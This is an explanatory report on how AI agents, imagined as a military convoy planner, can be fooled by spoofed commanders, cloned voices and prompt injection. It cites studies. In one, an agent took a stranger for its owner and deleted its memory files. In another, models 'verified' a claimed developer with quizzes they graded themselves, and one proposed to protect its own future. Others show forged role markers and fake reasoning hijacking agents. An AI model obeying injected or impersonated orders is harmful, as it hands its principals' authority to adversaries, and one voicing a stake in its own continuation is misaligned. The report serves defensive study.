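# Authenticating commanders to AI systems: stolen credentials, spoofed orders and injected instructions

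## What must an AI know about an order before acting on it?

Command authentication means checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it before anyone carries it out. Armed forces used seals, passwords and code books for this long before computers, and an officer who received a strange order could also call the sender to check. AI systems now receive some orders directly. A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as sending a message or changing a truck's route. Its principals are the people or bodies whose orders it should follow, within limits. An adversary who can pass for a principal can use the agent without tampering with it.

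Most of what researchers know about such attacks comes from studies of civilian AI agents that handle email, write code or browse the web. How far those findings apply to military systems, which use closed networks and dedicated radios, is partly a matter of judgment.

### One order, five questions

Suppose an AI agent plans supply convoys for a brigade. At 14:00 it receives an order in the name of the brigade's logistics officer, a major: "send convoy 7 over the north bridge before 18:00". AI can help the US military with supply lines, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A false order can kill the drivers even though the agent controls no weapon.

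Five questions about the order need an answer before the agent acts:

1. Who sent it? Establishing this is authentication.
2. Is the text the same as when it left the sender? If so, the order has integrity.
3. Is it current? An order has freshness if it is not an old one that somebody has sent again (a replay).
4. May this sender order this particular action? That is authorization.
5. Is it lawful, and did it come through the proper institutional process? That is legitimacy.

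These need separate checks, rather than a single judgment that the order is genuine, because an order can pass four of them and fail the fifth. Suppose the major wrote "south bridge" and someone with access to the radio network changed one word. The major did send an order, minutes ago, and has the authority to route convoys over either bridge. The order fails only the integrity check, but the convoy still drives to the wrong bridge.

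A failure of freshness can be just as hard to notice. The order gives an hour but no date, so it could apply to any day. An adversary can record the major's order on Monday and replay it unaltered on Thursday, after the north bridge has come within range of enemy guns.

An order can be unauthorized even when no adversary is involved. Suppose a major in the neighbouring brigade, who controls convoys 1 to 5, types a 7 by mistake when ordering a convoy to cross. The agent has correctly identified the major, the message is intact and current, and the crossing is lawful, but the major has no authority over convoy 7.

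Legitimacy is different because an order can be unlawful even when nothing is wrong with the message. Suppose a ceasefire took effect at noon and closed the north bridge to military traffic. At 14:00 the right major sends an order for convoy 7 to cross that bridge. The order arrives unaltered, and the agent's permissions list gives this major authority over convoy 7 and all the bridges in the sector. The order passes four checks but is still unlawful. The agent can look up a permission in a list, but to catch the ceasefire violation it would need to know the agreement and apply it correctly. If people dispute how the agreement applies, checking the message can't determine who should decide.

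Authentication is harder to separate from the other questions, because a mistake on the first makes the answer to the fourth unreliable. If an impostor poses as the major, the agent checks the real major's permissions, finds that they cover the order, and wrongly concludes that the sender is authorized to give it.

### How an order reaches a language model

In well-built ordinary software, commands and data enter separately. For example, the programmer of a convoy database writes the command in advance ("find the convoy whose name is ___"), and the database treats whatever a user types into the blank as a value. If the user types a command to delete all records, the database searches for a convoy with that name and finds none. Programs that paste the user's text straight into the command lose this protection. Attackers have exploited that mistake for decades, and the standard fix is to separate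 commands from data.

A language model has no such blank. Its input is one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the software around the model assembles it from several sources: system instructions, in which the operator sets standing rules; user messages; and tool results, which are what the agent gets back when it opens a file or queries a map. The software labels each stretch of text with a role, which records where it came from. At 14:00 the convoy agent's input might contain the brigade's rules on convoy spacing, the major's order and a road report that the agent has just fetched, one after the other, and the model computes its next output from all of it.

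The labels have an effect because developers train models to apply an instruction hierarchy, which ranks roles for cases where instructions conflict. Under this ranking, the brigade's rules should outweigh the major's message, and the model should not treat anything in the road report as an order. But the ranking is only learned, and models misread roles because of how they learn. No separate mechanism inside the model stops a sentence in the road report from affecting the output as the major's order does.

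A second limitation is that a role identifies only a channel. The label "user" records that text came in through the user's connection, but the major's clerk, or a stranger at the major's unlocked laptop, would get the same label. Better training would not fix this, because even a model that followed roles perfectly would not know who sent the order.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Cryptography offers an answer that does not depend on how the model reads the text. It starts with the hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a message. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns a message of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same message always gives the same hash, but changing "north" to "south" gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different messages with the same SHA-256 hash.

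A recipient who has the correct hash can detect any alteration to an order. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an adversary who changes the bridge named in the order can also compute the hash of the changed order and send the two together. A hash alone protects integrity only if it travels by a route that the adversary can't tamper with.

A digital signature removes that condition. The major holds a private key, which is a very large secret number, and gives out a matching public key. Signing software computes a value from the private key and the order (in practice, from the order's hash), and anyone with the public key can check it:

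- signature = Sign(private key, order)
- Verify(public key, order, signature) = valid or invalid

The check fails if even one character of the order changes, and nobody without the private key has a practical way to produce a valid signature. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of integrity, and also of authentication as long as only the major has the key. It helps much less with the other three questions. An undated order signed on Monday still verifies on Thursday, and a signed order to break the ceasefire also verifies.

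### Three ways to give a false order

The simplest attack is impersonation. The adversary has none of the major's keys or passwords and just claims to be the major, in a typed message with the right jargon or in a cloned voice. This defeats authentication when the agent judges identity by how a message looks or sounds, and authorization then fails too, for the reason above. If the agent's operators require a valid signature, a bare claim fails, and the adversary has a reason to steal the signing key.

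A credential is something a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a key, a password, or a session token (the temporary pass a system issues after login). A thief who steals the major's private key can write a new order and sign it. The text is intact and current, and the major's permissions cover it. The signature check works as designed, but authentication still fails because the check establishes which key signed the order, not who used it. The thief can order whatever the major could until someone notices and revokes the key (declares it no longer valid).

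A prompt injection doesn't require the adversary to send the agent an order. The adversary instead plants text in material the model will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a line planted in the road report might lead the agent to send convoy 7 by another route. The agent's software handles the report as data, so nobody asks any of the five questions about that line. In role spoofing, the adversary also makes the text appear to come from a more trusted role, so the model gets a wrong answer to "who sent it?" rather than no answer.

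Either way, the attack defeats authentication inside the model. It also complicates integrity, because the major's signed order stays in the input, unaltered and verifiable, while the agent carries out something else. The signature helps here only if software outside the model compares the agent's action with what the major signed.

An attacker can defeat freshness by replaying a recording of an earlier order, without stealing credentials, spoofing an order or injecting instructions. Legitimacy can fail even without an adversary, when a real major uses the real key to give an unlawful order.

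### Chain of command in US policy

U.S. presidential policy now addresses these questions. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI across the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It gives the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The stated aim is to adopt "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

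The memorandum defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control toward a lawful objective. That definition covers three of the five questions: who the individual is, whether that person holds the authority, and whether the purpose is lawful. The memorandum gives no procedure for a machine to answer them, but it does order a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices within 120 days, where such a procedure would naturally belong.

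The gap matters because the White House also wants military AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The definition does not specify whose objectives. If a convoy agent cannot tell its commander from an impostor, it will follow the impostor's instructions just as readily.

Accountability also depends on an order coming from someone in the chain of command. A defense official told the news outlet NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also favors keeping humans responsible in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. But if convoy 7 moves on a forged order, nobody in the chain of command gave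 it. In the same article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out that the memo leaves open whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful.

The 90 days ran out on September 3. At the end of that month the Pentagon had still not published a revised directive, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on a Washington Post story. An unpublished revision could still exist. In April the Pentagon rewrote its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the change came out only when Bloomberg reviewed the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Without a public text, outsiders can't tell whether any update to the directive deals with authenticating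 orders.

The version to follow is therefore the one from January 2023, the latest update that the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists for a policy first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by AP. Garamone (2023) explained in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that those who authorize or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. In a letter warning against a hasty rewrite, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures keep a weapon within geographic limits and ensure that its use can be terminated.

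FAS's *weapons autonomy* recorded that the directive's 2012 text already counted spoofing and jamming among the causes of failure that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. But the directive covers weapon systems, so an agent that only plans supply convoys would seem to fall outside it. Its central safeguard, human judgment, also rests on the assumption that the right person is giving the order.

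Human judgment may come later in the process than it used to. The April targeting doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reported, though the Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In September the United States and Russia forced a requirement for human review of AI-selected targets out of a draft United Nations framework, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). People who monitor actions instead of starting them may lose the chance to notice a forged order before the AI begins to carry it out.

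The list of people entitled to give orders may also change. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set deadlines of January 7, 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander and October 1, 2027 for initial operations. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the Army's own plans for autonomous systems, which are due for faster fielding by fiscal year 2028. The plans include resupply by watercraft, a task similar to convoy 7's.

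Accounts differ on who can create AUTOWARCOM. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorized by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can establish one under existing law and need only notify Congress within 60 days, though the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. The second account is more persuasive because it cites the legal provision and a precedent, the re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019. Support in Congress looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress passes no legislation, the memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate whatever authorities are available. Any unmanned system that checks its orders against a list of authorized commanders would then need that list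 updated whenever the secretary delegates authority.

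## Can an AI identify its commander from the conversation alone?

The easiest way for an AI to authenticate a commander is the way people do it on the phone, by name, manner, knowledge and voice, because nobody has to issue keys or install anything. Suppose the convoy agent gets a message from an account in the major's name. The message has the major's clipped style and mentions that convoy 7 lost a truck on Tuesday. How strongly does this suggest that the major sent it?

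Probability theory gives a way to measure it. Divide the chance that the real major would send such a message by the chance that an impostor would:

- strength of evidence = P(message | major) ÷ P(message | impostor)

If the agent starts with even odds, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes the odds 1,000 to 1 in favor of the major, while a ratio of 1 leaves them even. A random prankster would almost never know about the lost truck, so against pranksters the ratio is huge. An enemy who has listened to the brigade's radio all week knows about the truck, so against that enemy the ratio is close to 1. The message is the same in both cases, so to weigh it properly the agent would have to know what its adversary knows, and the conversation doesn't contain that information.

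### A borrowed display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, stored memory and tools. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat platform. Ash, the agent in the eighth case study, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

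The attack failed at first. A researcher who did not own Ash kept asking it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and told the researcher that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed too, because a Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes, and Ash had tracked the IDs in that channel and detected the mismatch.

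The researcher, still using the name "Chris", then opened a new private channel with Ash. The model's input there did not include the earlier conversation, so it contained no sign that this person was suspect. Ash took the researcher for its owner based only on the display name and tone. At the researcher's request, it began preparing a system shutdown and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher was also able to change Ash's name and reassign administrator access.

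Ash's success in the first channel was therefore less impressive than it looked, because catching an account changing its name only required comparing two messages. Ash had apparently never had a record of which ID belonged to Chris, so in a new channel it had nothing to compare the stranger's ID with.

Shapira and colleagues propose writing the owner's user ID into the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in any channel. That would probably have stopped this attack. They describe it as a partial fix because it depends on Discord. An agent that also takes orders by email, by phone or from other agents needs an equally stable identifier on each channel, and some channels don't have one. The ID also identifies an account rather than a person, so a thief logged in as Chris would pass the check.

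Another of their tests came close to that situation. A researcher posing as Andy, the owner of two other agents named Doug and Mira, emailed them that an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts. Both agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was really Andy, and took the "yes" as proof. An impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on the same account.

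The researcher then offered photographs and answers to personal questions as proof. Doug objected that accepting these would let the sender decide what counts as proof. Shapira and colleagues consider that reasoning sound but point out that it would also shut out a real owner who had lost the account. An agent with no independent way to check identity has to risk either accepting an impostor or rejecting its owner.

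These cases show that such failures happen, but Shapira and colleagues write in a later web version of the study that they did not aim to estimate failure rates. They also acknowledge that their setup ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels. A military unit would presumably not let strangers open a private chat with its convoy agent. The weakness doesn't depend on Discord, though. Ash's instructions named an owner but gave the model no way to verify that a speaker was that owner, and a closed network has the same problem once an adversary is inside it.

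### A test that the model sets and grades itself

Perhaps the agent should ask questions to check who is giving the orders, as banks do when a customer calls. A major ought to know things about the brigade that an outsider doesn't.

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested a version of this question on five language models. The user claimed to have helped build the model and asked whether it could confirm this from the conversation. All five models rejected the bare claim. The user then asked for ten questions that would separate a real developer from an ordinary user, answered the model's questions, and requested a verdict. Abbas and Xu had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. The user never supplied a password, key or company login.

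| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Declined to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Wrote one, but only as a test of knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote and graded one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote and graded one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote and graded one | Accepted the user as its developer |

Claude declined because it had no authoritative information to check the answers against. Mistral had no such information either, but it asked about undisclosed datasets and proprietary evaluation metrics, then judged that the replies matched what a developer would know. Qwen welcomed the user back to the team and offered help with the codebase. Llama went furthest, proposing that it and the user work together to protect its future. It also claimed to see details of the machine it was running on, some of which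 were wrong.

The procedure is circular, which is easier to see with the steps written out. Call the model M and the user U:

- M(claimed role) → questions
- U(questions) → answers
- M(questions, answers) → verdict

A bank can verify callers with security questions because it recorded the right answers before the call. A model relying only on the conversation writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer and grades the replies, all without outside facts to check them against. Harder questions don't help, because the model can still only judge whether the answers sound plausible, and an impostor can get plausible answers from public documents or another chatbot. Developers do give models rules for handling claims they can't verify, but those rules don't provide the answers needed to check a commander's identity.

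The false verdicts had limited consequences. Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the user's new status changed what they would disclose or which tools they would use, and both answered that it did not. They did not ask Llama the same questions, but it kept refusing requests for server names, keys and other secrets. So a model can misidentify the user and still judge correctly what the user may have. However, the answers from Qwen and Mistral are only statements made in a chat, and neither model had a sensitive tool to misuse.

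An agent may carry its conclusion about a user's identity into later conversations, because many agents save summaries. If a summary records that the user is a verified developer, the agent may treat this as fact in the next session, even though it is based only on the model's own quiz. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but they recommend storing every identity with its issuer, level of assurance and expiry date, in fields that text from the model can't create or upgrade. A convoy agent built this way could still be fooled in conversation, but the mistake would not give the user any permissions.

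The study is very small. It reports one outcome per model with no failure rates, the Llama test followed a longer script than the others, and the paper gives no version numbers for ChatGPT and Claude. The results can't support a ranking of companies, but they show that a model can correctly state that it has no way to verify a user and then, a few messages later, claim to have verified them.

### Voices as proof

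A voice seems harder to fake than a name. Speaker verification software turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, compares this with a stored sample from the real person, and accepts the caller if the two are as similar as the operator requires.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested voice-authentication software at a strict threshold, where it would wrongly accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The clones passed 43%, 56% or 83% of the time, depending on the program. Training a clone took at most about two hours on one graphics processor. Many senior officers have given more than 20 minutes of public speeches.

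The ratio from the start of this section shows how much cloning weakens a match. If, for illustration, the software accepts the real speaker 95% of the time, a match has a strength of 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,500, against an ordinary impostor. Against the best of the three cloning programs, the strength is 0.95 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.1. Cloning therefore reduces a match from near-proof to almost no evidence, and the operator can't tell from the match which kind of caller is on the line.

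A second program could check for synthetic speech, but an adversary can make detection harder by choosing a generator that the program's makers haven't seen. Researchers usually grade these detectors by equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally likely. Random guessing would score 50%. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tried scored 0.83% on clones from the programs it had trained on, but about 25% on speech from eight newer systems it had not encountered. The second test used only 326 clips, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

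Background noise also raised the rate from 0.83% to 16%, which matters for any system that receives audio from a field radio. Training the detector on noisy recordings brought the rate down to 2.6%.

Some language models now take audio directly, so the convoy agent could try to recognize the major's voice itself. Current evidence suggests it would do this less accurately than dedicated software. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that such models had limited ability without special training. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on pairs of recordings from celebrity interviews. Their equal error rates ranged from about 22% to 48%, compared with less than 1% for a dedicated system. Newer models may do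 better.

Most of these models named the speaker's gender correctly more than 90% of the time, and several were good at accents. But when every pair consisted of two speakers of the same gender, GPT-4o's error rate rose from about 22% to 39%. It was much better at recognizing what kind of person was speaking than at identifying the individual. An adversary with the same sex and accent as the commander might not need to clone the commander's voice.

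Thebaud and colleagues reduced a small language model's error rate to about 1% on one test by feeding it the output of a dedicated speaker verification system. In tests by Hong and colleagues, cloned voices fooled a system of the same design, so the improvement probably wouldn't hold against a clone.

A model can also learn to detect human impostors and cloned voices together. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two audio models could sort recordings into the true speaker, another human and a synthetic voice. Without task-specific training, the models got 28% and 44% right, which is near chance. Training raised both to about 85%, and the best version reached 89%, slightly ahead of the best conventional system tested. That version still got about one recording in nine wrong, so it might be good enough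 to flag a suspicious call but is far too unreliable to authorize a convoy.

Having a person take the call instead of the AI doesn't solve the problem. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They listened for hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, all of which speech generators can now produce.

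### Officials impersonated in practice

Impostors already use these tools to pose as people in authority. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 somebody pretending to be US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, Signal and voicemail. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". In a similar case that became public in May 2025, some people received calls in a voice that sounded like White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, but the calls did not come from her number.

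The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces these impersonations back to 2023 and warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The impostors typically start with a text message and almost immediately ask the target to move to an encrypted app. This resembles the attack on Ash because the target has no message history with the real official in the new channel to compare against.

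Arab News' *Mexico busts network that used AI to clone VIP voices* reports that Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer and members of his family on suspicion of extorting judges, governors and staff of the presidency. Investigators say someone posing as a high official's assistant would phone first, and the supposed official would call soon afterwards in a cloned voice, citing "orders from on high". Victims were expecting the second call, so they had less reason to question the voice.

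A fake doesn't have to be good to deceive someone, as a case in Singapore shows. In May 2026, police reported that a businessman had transferred at least S$4.9 million after joining a Zoom call that seemed to include Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials (The Straits Times, *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong*). Police later pointed out that the lips did not match the sound and that all the "participants" appeared in a single window (Must Share News, *Deepfakes of PM Wong & other senior govt officials used in impersonation scam*). The scammers had apparently laid false speech over old video and broadcast it from one account.

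The call was probably convincing because of the messages and documents that supported it. The victim had received a WhatsApp message with the cabinet secretary's photo, an email, a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of guarantee with the prime minister's signature. The scammers controlled all of these, though they looked like separate sources that agreed with one another. An AI would make the same mistake if it counted agreeing messages as independent evidence, as Doug and Mira did on a smaller scale. The fraud came to light when the victim contacted the real cabinet secretary.

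Evidence from military settings is thinner. In late 2025, the company Reality Defender supplied fabricated media for a NATO experiment on how AI-generated content affects experienced war planners. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that the planners repeatedly ignored detailed, verified reports that no threat was imminent and ordered military action based on one fake news video.

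Rauschenbach heads the public sector business of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. The account omits the number of participants and mentions no comparison group that didn't see the video, so readers can't tell how much difference the video made. It ends by recommending the company's product. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies on the company's post and adds no independent confirmation. The video posed as news and nobody impersonated a commander, so the experiment tested something slightly different from a false order. If the result is right, it is mainly a warning about the people who supervise military AI, because an agent that passes a doubtful order to a human under time pressure may get a worse decision than it would have made itself.

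### Bringing in a fact the impostor didn't supply

The FBI advises anyone who gets a suspicious call from a supposed official to find the official's number independently and call it. This works, as contacting the real cabinet secretary did, because the impostor doesn't control the source of the number, however perfectly they imitate the official's voice.

The convoy agent's operators can do something similar. Before any order arrives, they store the major's account ID, phone line or public key, and software checks each order against that record or calls the major back. The record has to be stored where messages can't change it. Ash could edit its own instruction files, so even with Chris's user ID in them, anyone who fooled Ash once could have gotten it to replace the ID.

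A secret word, which the FBI suggests for families, is a partial exception, because the sender proves identity by saying it in the conversation. But the two sides have to agree on the word beforehand, and anyone who overhears the major using it can use it later. A language model that has the word in its input might also reveal it. A digital signature avoids the risks of eavesdropping and leaks, since the major never sends the private key and the agent never holds it.

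Names, knowledge and voices are still useful, but more for exposing an impostor than for confirming a commander. Ash caught the first attempt by noticing a mismatch. A careless impostor will often get the convoy numbers wrong or speak in a stranger's voice, which the real major will rarely do. The convoy agent should treat such errors as a reason to hold an order, but it should not carry out an order just because the voice and details are right.

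## How does text from an adversary come to pass for an order?

Storing the major's public key in advance protects the channel that carries the major's orders, but the convoy agent also reads road reports, weather bulletins and emails to plan a route. Strangers may have written some of these documents, and any of them could carry a prompt injection.

### From a road report to a moving convoy

Suppose the major's order to send convoy 7 over the north bridge is genuine, current and correctly signed. A prompt injection could still divert the trucks:

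1. The agent fetches the latest road report, as it does before every trip.
2. The report contains a line that an adversary has added, which tells the reader to send the convoy along the river instead.
3. The agent's software places the whole report in the model's input, after the brigade's rules and the major's order.
4. The model computes its next output from all of this text and produces a command to the routing tool: convoy 7, river road.
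5. The routing tool checks whether the agent may route convoy 7, finds that it may, and sends the new route to the drivers.

The only mistake was in step 4, where the model treated a line in a report as an instruction. Nobody broke into anything, and the adversary did not need permission to route convoys because the agent already had it.

David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a civilian example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. Developers can completely prevent the similar attack on databases, but David C warns that they may never be able to do so for language models. He advises them to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

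### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. The directory also held the company's billing records.

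Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user typed in the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Each piece of software did what its programmers intended. The failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. To overwrite the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, and an ordinary user would not have one.

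The convoy agent is a deputy in the same sense. It has the brigade's authority over convoys, it reads text from many people, and its call to the routing tool doesn't record whose sentence led to it. The compiler's programmers could find the place in the code where a user's file name came in, but a language model has no such place. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what they can do.

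### Markers that an adversary can imitate

Role labels are supposed to solve this problem. The software writes them using reserved tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that mark where a message begins and ends. Ordinary text should never produce a reserved token. If an adversary types a marker's characters into the road report, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) should split them into several ordinary tokens. The imitation looks the same as the real marker on a screen, but the model receives different input.

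A model could therefore identify the source of any text by finding the last reserved token before it and reading the role written there. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, proved that a tiny two-layer model can follow this rule up to a chosen input length, even when a message contains imitation markers. So a language model can in principle track sources without a built-in distinction between instructions and data.

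Tracking sources would not remove every danger, however. The agent has to use the road report in its plans, or it would send trucks over a collapsed bridge. A correct label shows that a sentence came from the report, but the model still has to judge whether the sentence is information about the road or an attempt to give orders.

Some software also turns forged markers into real ones. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, report that vLLM, a common program for running language models, can convert a marker typed into a tool result into the actual reserved token. They ran the same attacks with the forged markers encoded as reserved tokens and as ordinary text. Using ordinary text cut the attackers' success by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four families of open models. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points, because the model could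 still recognize the forged message from its wording when it reasoned first. With that reasoning suppressed, the reduction grew to 50 points.

The usual remedy is a tokenizer setting, but it covers only the tokens listed as special in a model's configuration file. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found that the setting left the markers around tool output unprotected in 255 of them. A military unit that ran an open model on its own closed network would have to find and fix this gap itself.

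Models also differ in how much weight they give to genuine labels. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When the operator's policy came first, in the system message, every Qwen model followed later lines instead in most conflicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most conflicts when they acted. A brigade that replaced one model with another could therefore weaken its standing rules without changing their wording.

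### Text that sounds like the user

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models to find out why a model with correct labels would still get the source of a text wrong. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text placed under each of five role labels, so that the label was the only thing the probes could learn to detect.

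They then ran a probe on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. The conversation included some of the model's own reasoning, which has a recognizable clipped style. For each token, the probe estimated the probability that the model was representing it as its own reasoning. The reasoning passages averaged:

- 85% with the correct labels
- 83% with all labels removed
- 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as coming from the user

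The label made almost no difference, and Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested four models on 200 real conversations. When they relabelled the users' messages as tool output, the probes still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, of being user text. The probability for tool output never exceeded 20%. The convoy agent faces the same problem when somebody hides a request in a road report and phrases it the way a major would.

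Attacks on the models support this explanation. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarize 100 web pages, each containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 0% to 2% of the time on most of the models and 26% on one. When they added a paragraph of fake reasoning in the model's own style, it worked 56% to 70% of the time.

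The quality of the fake reasoning hardly mattered. In a related test, in which users asked chatbots for harmful help, absurd justifications such as the color of the user's shirt succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. But when the researchers rewrote the fake reasoning in ordinary prose without changing its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the models were responding to style, because a model weighing the argument would have responded differently to absurd and plausible justifications and would not have been affected by the rewording.

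In another experiment, Ye and colleagues tested fake user commands. They wrapped one command in 212 framings, some of which simply declared that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent. The success rate rose from 2% where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text to 70% where it gave the highest. This result is weaker than the one from rewriting because some framings may have been more persuasive for other reasons. However, the relationship persisted when the researchers allowed for which role each framing declared.

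The probes need access to a model's internal activity, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open models, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced the closed models they attacked, such as GPT-5 and o4-mini.

### The same request from the user and from an impostor

Ye and colleagues attribute the confusion mostly to style. Edelman and colleagues tested newer models and found more mixed results. They distinguish content cues (the style and meaning of the text) from structure cues (the markers and role names around it). Content cues can mislead a model because a short request sounds like it came from a user and a block of data looks like tool output, however they are labeled. Structure cues can also mislead if the model accepts an imitation marker as a real one.

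To separate the effect of misleading content from that of fake markers, the researchers asked models whether a given snippet had come from a tool. In one version, they pasted several real messages into a single message, which made the content misleading without adding fake markers. In the other, they put imitation markers around random web text, whose style gave no clue to its source. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't establish that each model has a fixed pattern of weaknesses.

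Ordinary training does little to teach a model the correct rule for identifying the source of a message. In normal conversations the style, the role name and the reserved token all indicate the same source, so a model that relies on any of them gets the right answer. They indicate different sources only when somebody forges one of them.

An adversary can forge content and structure together. Edelman and colleagues did this in AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents carry out office tasks and attackers try to make them do something else. The injected text imitated the end of the tool's output, an answer from the model, and then a new message from the user. The researchers compared two situations:

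- In the control, the real user made the adversary's request after the agent had finished its first task.
- In the attack, the user never made that request, and it appeared only in the text that a tool returned.

They then divided one rate by the other:

- ratio = P(agent carries out the request | injected) ÷ P(agent carries out the request | real user asks)

The comparison is useful because a model may refuse a request for reasons unrelated to who sent it. If an agent would not forward a security code even for its owner, its refusal to forward one for an impostor is not evidence that it can tell the two apart. A ratio near 100% means the forged message had about as much authority as a real one.

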